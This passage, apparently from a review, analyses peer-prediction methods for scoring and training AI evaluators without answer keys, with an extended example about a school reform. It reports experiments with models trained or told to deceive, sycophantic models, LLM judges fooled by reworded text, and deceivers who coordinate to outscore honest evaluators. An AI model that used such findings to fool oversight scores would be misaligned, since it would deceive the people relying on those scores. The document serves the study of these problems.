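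- whether to estimate it directly from probabilities or by contrasting matched texts with mismatched ones;
- whether to split a text into tokens, split it into statements or keep it whole;
- whether to read off a model's token probabilities or ask it a question.

These choices give 12 workable combinations, only three of which had already been proposed, but the choices can't be mixed freely. GEM's token probabilities correlated at 0.46 and 0.48 with human ratings on two sets of peer reviews. Using the same probabilities to estimate the same quantity by contrasting texts gave correlations of −0.22 and −0.36.

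The best new combination modifies TVD-MI. It splits the peer's report into single claims and asks a language model whether the candidate's report supports each one, then does the same with claims from reports on other tasks. If the candidate's report supports six in ten of the peer's claims about the same task and one in ten claims about other tasks, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Generic remarks add little to the score because they support both kinds of claims.

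Xu and colleagues used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They ran 37 tests in which they made a text worse, which should have lowered its score. They ran another 30 in which they changed a text's style, length or tone without adding information, which should not have raised its score.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings (four datasets) | Failures when text got worse (of 37) | Failures under manipulation (of 30) |
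|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, whole reports | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, single claims | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Four language models as judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

The judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to manipulate. Newer models didn't solve this. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 18 of the manipulation tests, GPT-5 mini failed 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20. Haiku failed none when the claim-by-claim metric used it to check claims, which supports Robertson and Koyejo's view that what a model is asked matters more than which model is used.

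Agreement with human raters may also be a flawed target. The 2024 GEM paper cites an experiment in which human raters, too, gave higher marks to reviews padded with meaningless text. A metric that correctly ignores padding would agree less with those raters than one that rewards it.

GEM did worse than in 2024. Rewording reviews from ICLR 2026 raised their GEM scores by a small but statistically significant 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. GEM may have done worse because the new test let the rewriting model reorganise a review as well as polish it. Training can exploit even a small gain if it is reliable.

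The zero in the row for whole reports is weaker evidence of resistance to manipulation than it appears. A metric passes a manipulation test if its score doesn't rise significantly, so a metric that hardly reacts to anything passes easily. TVD-MI on whole reports missed 15 of the 37 cases in which the text had got worse. The claim-by-claim version missed only three, so its clean record under manipulation is stronger evidence. In all three misses, a model had written the replacement text from little context, such as a headline and opening paragraph or the question alone. Such text is fluent and on topic, and the judges often preferred it to the original.

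Xu and colleagues also show that manipulation can't raise an evaluator's expected score by more than twice the metric's estimation error. But the error has to be small on manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones, and a language model is most likely to go wrong on the manipulated ones. The study used only manipulations fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for whatever raises the score, but don't run any.

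### Reporting the archive is not judging the reform

A good summary needs only what is in the source, so it makes sense to reward summaries for preserving that content. But the archive does not contain the effect of the school reform, because no document records what would have happened without it. Two evaluators could reproduce the archive perfectly and still not know whether the reform worked.

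GEM and the 2026 metrics assume that two evaluators' texts are independent once the task is fixed, so whatever the texts share comes from the material both evaluators read, including any exaggerations in, for example, a town newspaper.

The experiments provide direct evidence of the gap. Xu and colleagues reversed the verdicts of reviews, for example from accept to reject, while keeping their topics and structure. On two of the three peer-review datasets, this had no significant effect on the whole-report version of TVD-MI. That isn't surprising, because a review recommending rejection is as easy to pair with another review of the same paper as one recommending acceptance.

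Robertson and Koyejo found something similar with reviews of ICLR papers. Reviews by a model told to make minimal effort scored 0.89, as did reviews that misreported the paper's results. Faithful model-written reviews scored 0.90, and human reviews scored 0.82. They say that TVD-MI measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and advise against using it alone to rank evaluators.

Splitting reports into claims helps, and the claim-by-claim metric penalised reversed verdicts on all three datasets. But the verdict is then only one claim among many. Suppose a peer's page makes nine claims about events and one about whether the reform worked. An evaluator that gets all nine events right but contradicts the verdict loses a tenth of a point, whether it or the peer is mistaken. An evaluator that gives no verdict loses the same amount. Training on this score would produce evaluators that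 report events carefully but have little incentive to get right the verdict the organiser wanted.

An organiser could try to remove the facts from the score by conditioning on a neutral summary of the archive, much as GEM-S conditions on an abstract, leaving only the judgment. But on the two-answer panel an honest judgment is worth only 0.066 nats before conditioning, while one sentence about evening meetings was worth 6.9 nats in the example above. A slight error in the model's forecast of a page could therefore outweigh the judgment.

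Separating the two tasks would be simpler. The organiser could use the claim-by-claim metric to check whether evaluators had read the archive, then ask for the verdict as a plain "better" or "not better" and score it with one of the multi-question rules. The written reports would help show that evaluators had made an effort, but their verdicts could still reflect surface signals and shared mistakes.

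## Scoring and training language models by peer prediction, 2025–2026

The experiments on written judgments scored existing texts, so the scores never affected how a model answered. Three groups of researchers have since used peer prediction to change how models answer, computing the reward without an answer key.

### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, builds on an earlier method called the consensus game. The consensus game rewards a model that writes answers (the generator) and a model that judges them (the discriminator) for agreeing with each other, so the two can settle on a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use several discriminators and reward them according to each other's labels instead of the generator's approval.

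Each round has four steps:

1. The generator receives a set of questions, with an instruction to answer each one correctly or incorrectly.
2. Each discriminator reads the answers separately and labels them correct or incorrect.
3. Kong's determinant rule pays each discriminator by comparing its labels with those of every other discriminator.
4. Each discriminator shifts its probabilities towards labels that would raise its payment. The generator shifts towards answers that the majority of discriminators label as its instruction intended.

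The shifts are small. Suppose a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, and adding probability to "correct" would raise its reward by 2 units more than adding the same amount to "incorrect". With the step size of 0.1 used in the experiments, the update multiplies the odds on "correct" by e^0.2, or 1.22, which raises the probability to 0.65. The paper calls the method training-free because it needs no fine-tuning.

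### What the updates lead to

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on each discriminator's regret, which is how much more it would have earned over all rounds by using the single policy that was best in hindsight. After *T* rounds, total regret is at most proportional to √*T*, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to a tenth. They also prove that the discriminators' final policies, and not just their average performance, converge to a truthful equilibrium if the step size decreases at a suitable rate. The experiments ran only ten updates, apparently with a fixed step size, so they don't test either result directly.

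The regret bound assumes that the payment is concave near the honest policy, meaning that each further step in the same direction adds less. This doesn't seem to hold with two labels. If a discriminator says "correct" with probability *a* when it believes an answer is right and *b* when it believes the answer is wrong, its expected payment is proportional to (*a* − *b*)². Raising *a* − *b* from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.12 to the square, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.36, so the gains grow as the discriminator becomes more honest.

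The updates should still reach honesty from a good starting point. But if *a* starts below *b*, they push the discriminator towards reporting the opposite of what it believes, which earns the same score as honesty. The paper calls the truthful equilibrium unique, but under the determinant rule a panel that always says "correct" is also in equilibrium. The truthful equilibrium can therefore be unique only among strategies close to honesty, where the paper assumes the models begin and where it confines their updates.

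### Better answers, but whose?

The experiments used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each, two from DeepSeek and one from Qwen. The Qwen model was also the generator. The benchmarks were two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table compares the majority's accuracy with that of the best of four earlier methods and that of individual discriminators.

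| Benchmark | Best earlier method | Peer Elicitation Games | Best discriminator alone, before | Weakest discriminator, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 70.5% → 91.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% | 82.9% | 57.2% → 86.2% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 42.4% → 69.0% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% | 17.4% | 15.2% → 20.1% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are 9 and 11 percentage points over earlier methods, and 4 and 8 points over the best discriminator. The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks because every method scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

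On MMLU, the weakest discriminator went from 42% to 69%, and all three finished within a percentage point of each other (last column). An honest discriminator reports its own judgment, and its scores can't teach it any science, so these results raise a question about what the method elicits. Chen and colleagues think it draws out knowledge the models already had, but they also say that each model learns to align with its more confident peers. To the extent that it does, the method pools judgments as well as eliciting them, and a discriminator's final label no longer shows what it concluded by itself.

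The proof assumes that the discriminators' judgments are independent once the right answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that the models run separately. That keeps the models from copying each other's labels, but they may still have learned the same mistakes in training. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has been limited to factual questions, and suggest extending it to policy-relevant summaries, which would be closer to the school reform.

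### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu and colleagues score whole written answers. To score one participant, the source, a separate model called the expert predicts the answer of another participant, the target. The expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the source's answer to it. As with the written reviews, the source's score is the amount by which its answers raise the log probability the expert assigns to the target's actual answer.

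In their illustration, three participants explain when a rule of evidence law doesn't apply. One of them, Eve, brings in a "mind-reading specialist". The expert gives a peer's answer a log probability of −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve loses 16.4 points. Her total across all targets is −16.7, compared with 34.9 and 33.8 for the other two.

Every participant serves as both source and target. Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know which role they are playing, so they have no reason to be careless as targets. Experts can also earn a score for accurate predictions, which a developer could use to train them, but the experiments did not train the experts.

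Their first theorem shows that if all participants and experts share one prior, answering and predicting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, so it doesn't cover participants that coordinate on a surface signal.

The second theorem drops the assumption that everyone has the same prior. Instead, it assumes that each person's prior is drawn independently from the same population of priors. No prior in that population may link two participants' answers too strongly, and no two priors may differ too much about how likely a participant is to give a particular answer. On a four-option question, it would be enough for everyone to give every option a probability of at least 1%. If the pool of participants and experts is large enough, then with high probability nobody can gain more than a small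 amount by lying.

"Large enough" may be very large. If *L* is the limit on how far two priors can differ, *ε* the gain from lying that the organiser will tolerate and *δ* the allowed chance of failure, the theorem's condition includes the term

(16*L*/*ε*²) ln(*L*/*ε*² + 1/*δ*).

In the four-option example, *L* is at most ln(0.97/0.01), or 4.6. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the term is about 45,000. Worst-case bounds like this are usually much too cautious, but the main experiments used a single expert and at most 16 participants, so the theorem is little help in explaining why the experiments worked.

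### Recovering a model that was trained to deceive

The training experiment used 37,079 questions in 85 domains, mostly from standard benchmarks, rewritten so that models had to answer in their own words. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, initially 50.8%. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it was helping to correct.

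| Deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer-prediction training | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper says that this training recovers most of the lost truthfulness, but "most" overstates a recovery of 50% to 60%. Accuracy had almost stopped rising after 3,200 steps, so longer training on the same pairs probably wouldn't have recovered much more. The result is still striking for such a small expert. Asking the same small model to judge the answers directly produced a worse training signal, as did asking a judge with 7 billion parameters.

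Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. However, they trained the model on a fixed set of pairs scored in advance. It couldn't try new answers and learn from their scores, as it would in most reinforcement learning, so it had little opportunity to find a weakness in the expert. The training restored some of what the model had stopped reporting, but they note that it hardly improved the accuracy of models that hadn't been trained to deceive.

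### Why a weaker expert might detect more

Qiu and colleagues also ran copies of one model, telling some to be informative and others to give false but very convincing answers, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. Peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much smaller than the participants. It worked even when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas a language model that rated the answers from 1 to 10 did worse than guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

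They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say after hearing an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony hurts a lot. A weaker expert therefore produces a wider gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources.

The pattern has exceptions. In tests with one honest and one deceptive participant, a Qwen expert with 7 billion parameters scored the honest one higher on 81% of questions when the participants had 1.5 billion parameters. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on 44% of questions when the participants had 7 billion, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

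Something else must also be at work in these two-participant tests. For an expert whose probabilities are fully consistent, the gain from using answer *x* to predict answer *y* is the same as the gain in the other direction, because

*P*(*y* | *x*)/*P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* | *y*)/*P*(*x*).

An honest participant and a deceptive one would therefore get the same score on every question for predicting each other. Under the first theorem, lying would lower the deceiver's score, but it would lower the honest participant's score by the same amount. The scores could give both participants a reason to be honest without identifying which one was honest.

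Real experts aren't that consistent, and the paper's basic algorithm also scores how well each participant's answer predicts itself. One or both of these must explain the differences in the two-participant tests. Neither is a reliable sign of honesty, yet Qiu and colleagues propose using such pairs to compare a new model with its predecessor. An organiser would do better to include a third participant, because two honest answers can then support each other against a false one.

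### The score and the right answer

Detecting a model that was told to lie is different from detecting a wrong answer. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues correlated each answer's score with whether the answer was correct.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Language model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

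They point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even when the score is useful. Averaged by domain, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.50. Neither point explains why the correlation changes sign. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones, so a developer who trained on those scores would be rewarding mistakes.

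Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best. For the school reform, the organiser would have to borrow those tasks from another subject, and results vary by subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An expert that passed a test on mathematics could therefore be useless for judging a town's history. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models have more similar priors about science and mathematics, which would make deception easier to detect there. If so, the method is weaker outside those subjects, where an organiser is less likely to have another way to score the answers.

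### One, two and three deceivers out of four

Qiu and colleagues then varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. The older mechanisms have the same kind of tipping point, although the participants in this experiment weren't adapting to each other.

With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when two of the four were deceptive. When three were deceptive, the results were mixed. One part of the paper says the small expert can still detect deception when most participants are deceptive, but the caption to the results calls this case an exception in which different measurements disagree.

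They also compared a single participant's scores when honest and when deceptive, keeping the others' answers the same. With the small expert, the participant scored higher on average when honest, whether one, two or three of the four participants were deceptive. This comparison is closer to training, which changes one model's answers and keeps the changes that raise its score. An organiser who wants to rank the participants has to compare them with each other, and a deceptive majority remains a problem for that purpose.

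The deceivers in these runs were not instructed to tell the same lie. If the school reform worked, deceivers can invent many false stories about why it failed, and two who invent different ones help the expert less than two honest evaluators do. Deceivers who agreed on a story beforehand would be a harder test. Qiu and colleagues suggest in a presentation of the work that a large and diverse pool of participants would make collusion harder. They suggest it would also help when a participant knows something nobody else does and so earns nothing for revealing it, because the participant could never be sure that it was the only one who knew. But they describe both ideas as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

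### The truth serum inside one model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reduce it by using the Bayesian truth serum as a reward. They sampled 64 responses to each question from one model and treated them as the serum's respondents. Each response contained a true-or-false answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". They scored each response with the equally weighted serum and trained the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, using a reinforcement-learning method that compares responses within the same group.

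A single model is an unusual panel, but it easily meets two of the serum's conditions, a large panel and a shared prior. The organiser can sample as many responses as the computing budget allows, and Mytsyk and colleagues can treat the responses as sharing a prior because they all come from the same model. Each response's signal is the conclusion it reaches, which varies because the model samples its reasoning at random.

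A version of the school example shows how the serum could reward flattery. Suppose the reform worked and 80% of the responses would honestly say "better". The user says that it failed, and half of the responses repeat the user's view whatever they concluded, so only 40% say "better". If the predictions don't account for the flattery, they average about 58.5% for "better" and 37% for "not better", as in the earlier honest panel. Saying "better" then scores ln(0.40/0.585), or −0.38, while repeating the user's view scores ln(0.60/0.37), or +0.48.

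If the predictions in the responses change to assume that half of the group follows the user, they average about 29% and 69%. The honest answer then scores +0.31, and following the user scores −0.14. The serum therefore rewards flattery until the predictions account for it, and penalises it afterwards.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove a general version of the second case. In a large enough group with accurate predictions, a response that follows the user has a lower expected score than an honest one, whatever share of the group is sycophantic. They also prove that the group can't raise its information score by having every response follow some other answering rule. But if every response gives the same answer and predicts it with certainty, they all score zero, so the scores don't push training in either direction. The paper acknowledges that none of this proves training will reduce sycophancy.

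### Fewer flips, mostly in one model

The main experiment used 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, capitals and common myths, each paired with a statement of a user's opinion. The base model was SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the model saw the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the model saw the opinion and fell by two percentage points when it didn't, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

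The effect didn't carry over well to other models. On the same test, flips fell by 9 points in Phi-3 but rose slightly in Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The researchers also had to pick the Phi-3 version by hand, because their automatic rule had chosen one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. Results were better on a second benchmark, in which users kept pushing back over five turns. All five models held their position for longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

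For comparison, three earlier methods train on correct answers, and the best of them cut flips to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. The serum, which is meant for cases without labels, is therefore a poor choice when an organiser has them.

### Paying for rarity

To find out which part of the reward mattered, Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3 with parts of the serum and with other mechanisms. The table gives changes in percentage points on the 100 test questions.

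| Reward | Answers that flip under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, from labels | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust serum with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

The failure of the information score fits the school example. Without a reward for accurate predictions, nothing makes the predictions catch up as flattery becomes more common, and the model converged on a single answer. In four of the five runs that used parts of the serum, the model also became more sycophantic for a while before improving, as the theory predicts, but each reward was tested in only one run, so this could be noise.

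It is more puzzling that the prediction score achieved most of the full serum's effect, since it depends only on how well a response predicts the group, not on the answer the response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. Their instructions told the model that it would be rewarded for answers that are more common than expected, which may have discouraged flattery regardless of the reward actually used. Alternatively, responses that side with the majority may also predict the group better, in which case rewarding good predictions would indirectly favour the majority's answer.

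The robust serum didn't help, despite its stronger guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium with as few as three respondents. The Peer Truth Serum worked almost as well as the full serum, even though it has a weaker guarantee and doesn't collect predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the successful mechanisms work because they reward rarer answers more, which helps an honest minority when most of the group has started to follow the user. The robust serum rewards a response for helping to predict a peer's response, even if both only repeat the user's opinion.

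They call this a conjecture. The robust serum compares each response with only two others, so its rewards are much noisier than the full serum's, which alone might explain why it failed. The result for the prediction score also counts against the conjecture. Still, the comparison suggests that a proof that honesty is an equilibrium is a poor guide to what training will do. It seems to matter more whether an honest answer earns more than a dishonest one in the group as it currently is.

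The reward targets what the model believes, which may not be correct. Mytsyk and colleagues say that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the error. Accuracy rose in their experiment because SmolLM3's beliefs were mostly correct and it had been abandoning them under pressure. Applied to the school reform, the serum might stop a model from agreeing with a mayor who calls the reform a success, but it would not correct a mistake that the model makes in all 64 responses.

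### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also works without an answer key, but it looks for a set of labels that fit together instead of scoring individual reports. A model labels every question, and the algorithm corrects labels that contradict each other. The algorithm then divides the questions into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and uses the trained model to relabel the part it left out. It does this for every part, merges the new labels, and repeats the process. Finally, it trains a model on the resulting labels.

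On the school panel, this would mean asking whether the verdicts on 180 towns help to predict the verdicts on the other 20. Like peer prediction, the method never uses the outcome, and labels can predict each other for bad reasons. If every town is labeled "better", the first 180 labels predict the rest perfectly, and so do labels based on whether a town's final report is polished. The check for contradictions can rule out some of these solutions, for example if the questions include both "the reform worked" and "the reform failed" for each town, but labels based on polish would still pass. The result therefore depends heavily on how good the model's first labels are, just as Peer Elicitation Games depend on starting near honesty. Qiu and colleagues list the connection between this method and theirs as a subject for future work.

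### What the answer keys were still for

The researchers tested all three peer-prediction systems mainly on questions with known answers, which they needed to measure accuracy. They also used those answers in ways that an organiser of the school panel couldn't. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by its performance on labelled tasks, and the wrong choice can turn the correlation with correctness negative. Mytsyk and colleagues needed labels to notice that a model had collapsed onto one answer. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so its flip rate looks perfect, and only its accuracy of about 50% revealed the collapse. They also used accuracy to pick the version of Phi-3 that they reported.

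An organiser could measure the flip rate without an answer key by asking each evaluator about the same towns twice, once with a note saying that the user thinks the reform failed, and counting how often the verdict changes. To catch evaluators that always give the same verdict, the organiser could add some towns where the result is obvious. An evaluator that passed both checks would be harder to sway, but its verdicts on the other towns could still be wrong.

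## Shared errors and collusion among AI evaluators, 2025–2026

Evaluators can agree because they each worked out the truth separately, because similar training led them to the same mistake, or because they coordinated. A scoring rule uses only their reports, which can look the same in all three cases.

### The reward for thinking alike

Take the panel with the even prior and signals that are right 80% of the time. Suppose that two evaluators learned from the same texts how to read an archive, and as a result they draw the same signal for half of the towns. For the other half, their signals are independent. They now agree with probability

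0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84,

and their score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rises from 0.18 to 0.34. Their mutual information rises from 0.066 to 0.25 nats and their squared determinant from 0.0081 to 0.029. But each evaluator is still right about only 80% of the towns.

The organiser can't tell this pair from two others that have nothing in common with it.

| How the two evaluators answer | Chance of agreeing | Score | Right answers |
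|---|---|---|---|
| Judge separately, with better signals | 0.84 | 0.34 | 91% |
| Share a signal for half the towns | 0.84 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Copy a list of random answers for 68% of towns, toss separate coins for the rest | 0.84 | 0.34 | 50% |

The evaluators in each pair say "better" half the time and disagree on 16% of towns, so any rule that uses only their reports must give all three pairs the same score. Adding a third evaluator of the same kind doesn't help, because all three would agree on 76% of towns in every case.

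The rule therefore rewards similarity as well as judgment. An evaluator that never made a mistake would agree with either member of the middle pair on 80% of towns and score 0.30, less than the pair's members score with each other. Training on this score would push a perfect evaluator towards the pair's mistakes.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a large panel can be. If evaluators err independently, the majority of a very large panel is almost always right. But if the whole panel shares one signal for half of the towns, and that signal is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about at most 90% of the towns (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), however many evaluators vote.

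### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used the published answers of several hundred models on two multiple-choice leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
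|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models picked the same wrong answer more often than random choice would produce. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Models' errors can easily overlap more than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. The comparison shows that the models' errors aren't independent, but not how much of the overlap comes from training.

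More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they picked the same answer about 60% of the time. The figure was about 74% when each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

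On the school panel, two evaluators that are both wrong about a town must give the same answer, since there are only two possible answers. The important measure there is how often they are wrong about the same towns. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to that kind of judgment. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates shared error, because any mistake in a human rating shows up as a deviation in every model.

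### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For the pair that shares half its signals, this is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is the share of towns for which they draw the same signal. For the pair that is right 91% of the time, it is zero. CAPA can separate the two pairs because it uses their accuracy, which an organiser can't measure for the school reform. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

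Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA (an average correlation of 0.84). More accurate models also tend to be more like a good judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model got 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model got 51%.

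Kim and colleagues explain how this happens. A judge that would get a question wrong itself marks answers with the same mistake as correct and the right answer as wrong. Judges therefore overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, just as the 80% evaluators would underrate a perfect colleague.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. They stress that these are correlations. The models date from early 2025 or before.

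More recent models don't always agree. In a study for a fact-checking company, Jordanova (2026) asked five frontier models to rate 997 real claims on a five-point scale from true to false, and they failed to reach the same verdict on 63% of them. This disagreement is not evidence that their errors are independent, since the pair that shares half its signals also disagrees about 16% of towns.

### Asking more models doesn't settle it

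If errors were independent, an organiser could get closer to the truth by polling more models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification* with five open models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 answers per question from each model and combined them in five ways, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. All the questions were yes-or-no or true-or-false. They included 100 each on facts, common sense and events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

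No method consistently beat a single answer, even with 25 times the computation, and on future events all of them did about as well as guessing. Each set had only 100 questions, which left margins of error of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, so the study can't rule out small gains.

The individual models correctly answered only 10% to 28% of the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so those that remain are largely ones that mislead models. They don't represent ordinary questions, but they are a good test of whether a poll can be used to detect a shared mistake. The surprisingly popular rule failed that test in the main results, where reversing its choices gave 80% accuracy, although the rule itself is described in an appendix as doing well on this set. The models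 evidently lacked the informed minority that the rule relies on.

On mathematics problems with no list of answers to choose from, when several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes the models' sampling more random, hardly helped. It changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) shows why repeated sampling from one model can be misleading. On graduate-level science questions, the samples settled on a wrong answer in 42% to 60% of cases across four settings. A calculation that treated all questions as equally difficult predicted 0.6% or less in three of those settings. The model's mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, where more samples made the wrong answer look more certain.

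Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then showed models strings of 32 random characters, so that knowledge could not help, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still tended to choose the same letter for the same string. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as high as 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a two-answer question with both answers equally common, a kappa of 0.35 corresponds to a score of 0.175 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If the effect carried over to such questions, the most similar pair could score nearly as high on meaningless text as the 0.18 that honest, independent evaluators score by reading the archive.

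The models were also better at predicting other models' answers than at finding the right answer. Reciprocal scoring and the serum's prediction score reward that skill at prediction.

### How much variety helps

A standard formula shows why variety matters more than numbers. If every pair of evaluators has an error correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them reduces random error as much as averaging

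*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With the correlation of 0.5 in the school example, ten evaluators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. If the correlation were 0.1, a large panel could be worth up to ten.

Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation but does not eliminate it. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture would pick the same wrong answer about 54% of the time. With different developers and architectures, the figure is about 40%, still three times the random rate.

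Even so, a varied panel can be worthwhile. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the majority answer of independently trained models can be a better guide on reasoning problems than a process reward model, a model trained to grade the steps of a solution. It identifies the independence of the models' errors as the decisive factor. This is consistent with Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who expect polling to help where models have genuinely different training data or objectives. But an organiser has to know in advance that the models' errors are independent, and checking this requires questions with known answers.

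Prompts seem a weaker remedy than training. An instruction to look for evidence of failure may change what an evaluator reports without changing how it misreads a source. The organiser could do more by giving evaluators different documents, such as newspapers to some and council minutes to others. Errors in the newspapers would affect only some evaluators, although all of them might still misread official language in the same way.

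Discussion could undo any independence the organiser had achieved among evaluators. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models discussed factual claims, and some groups confidently agreed on false ones. Which models could communicate with each other had little effect on the group's conclusions.

The correlation between models' errors may also depend on whether the item they are judging is good or bad. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found this pattern in 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions.

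On the school panel, suppose three evaluators always share a signal where the reform failed but have independent signals where it worked. Each pair still agrees on 84% of towns overall. All three say "better" in 51% of the towns where the reform worked and 20% of those where it failed, so a unanimous "better" is right 72% of the time, less often than a single evaluator's "better" (80%). A unanimous "not better" is right 99% of the time. An organiser who knew only the overall rate of agreement would treat the two unanimous verdicts as equally reliable.

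### Models that rank each other

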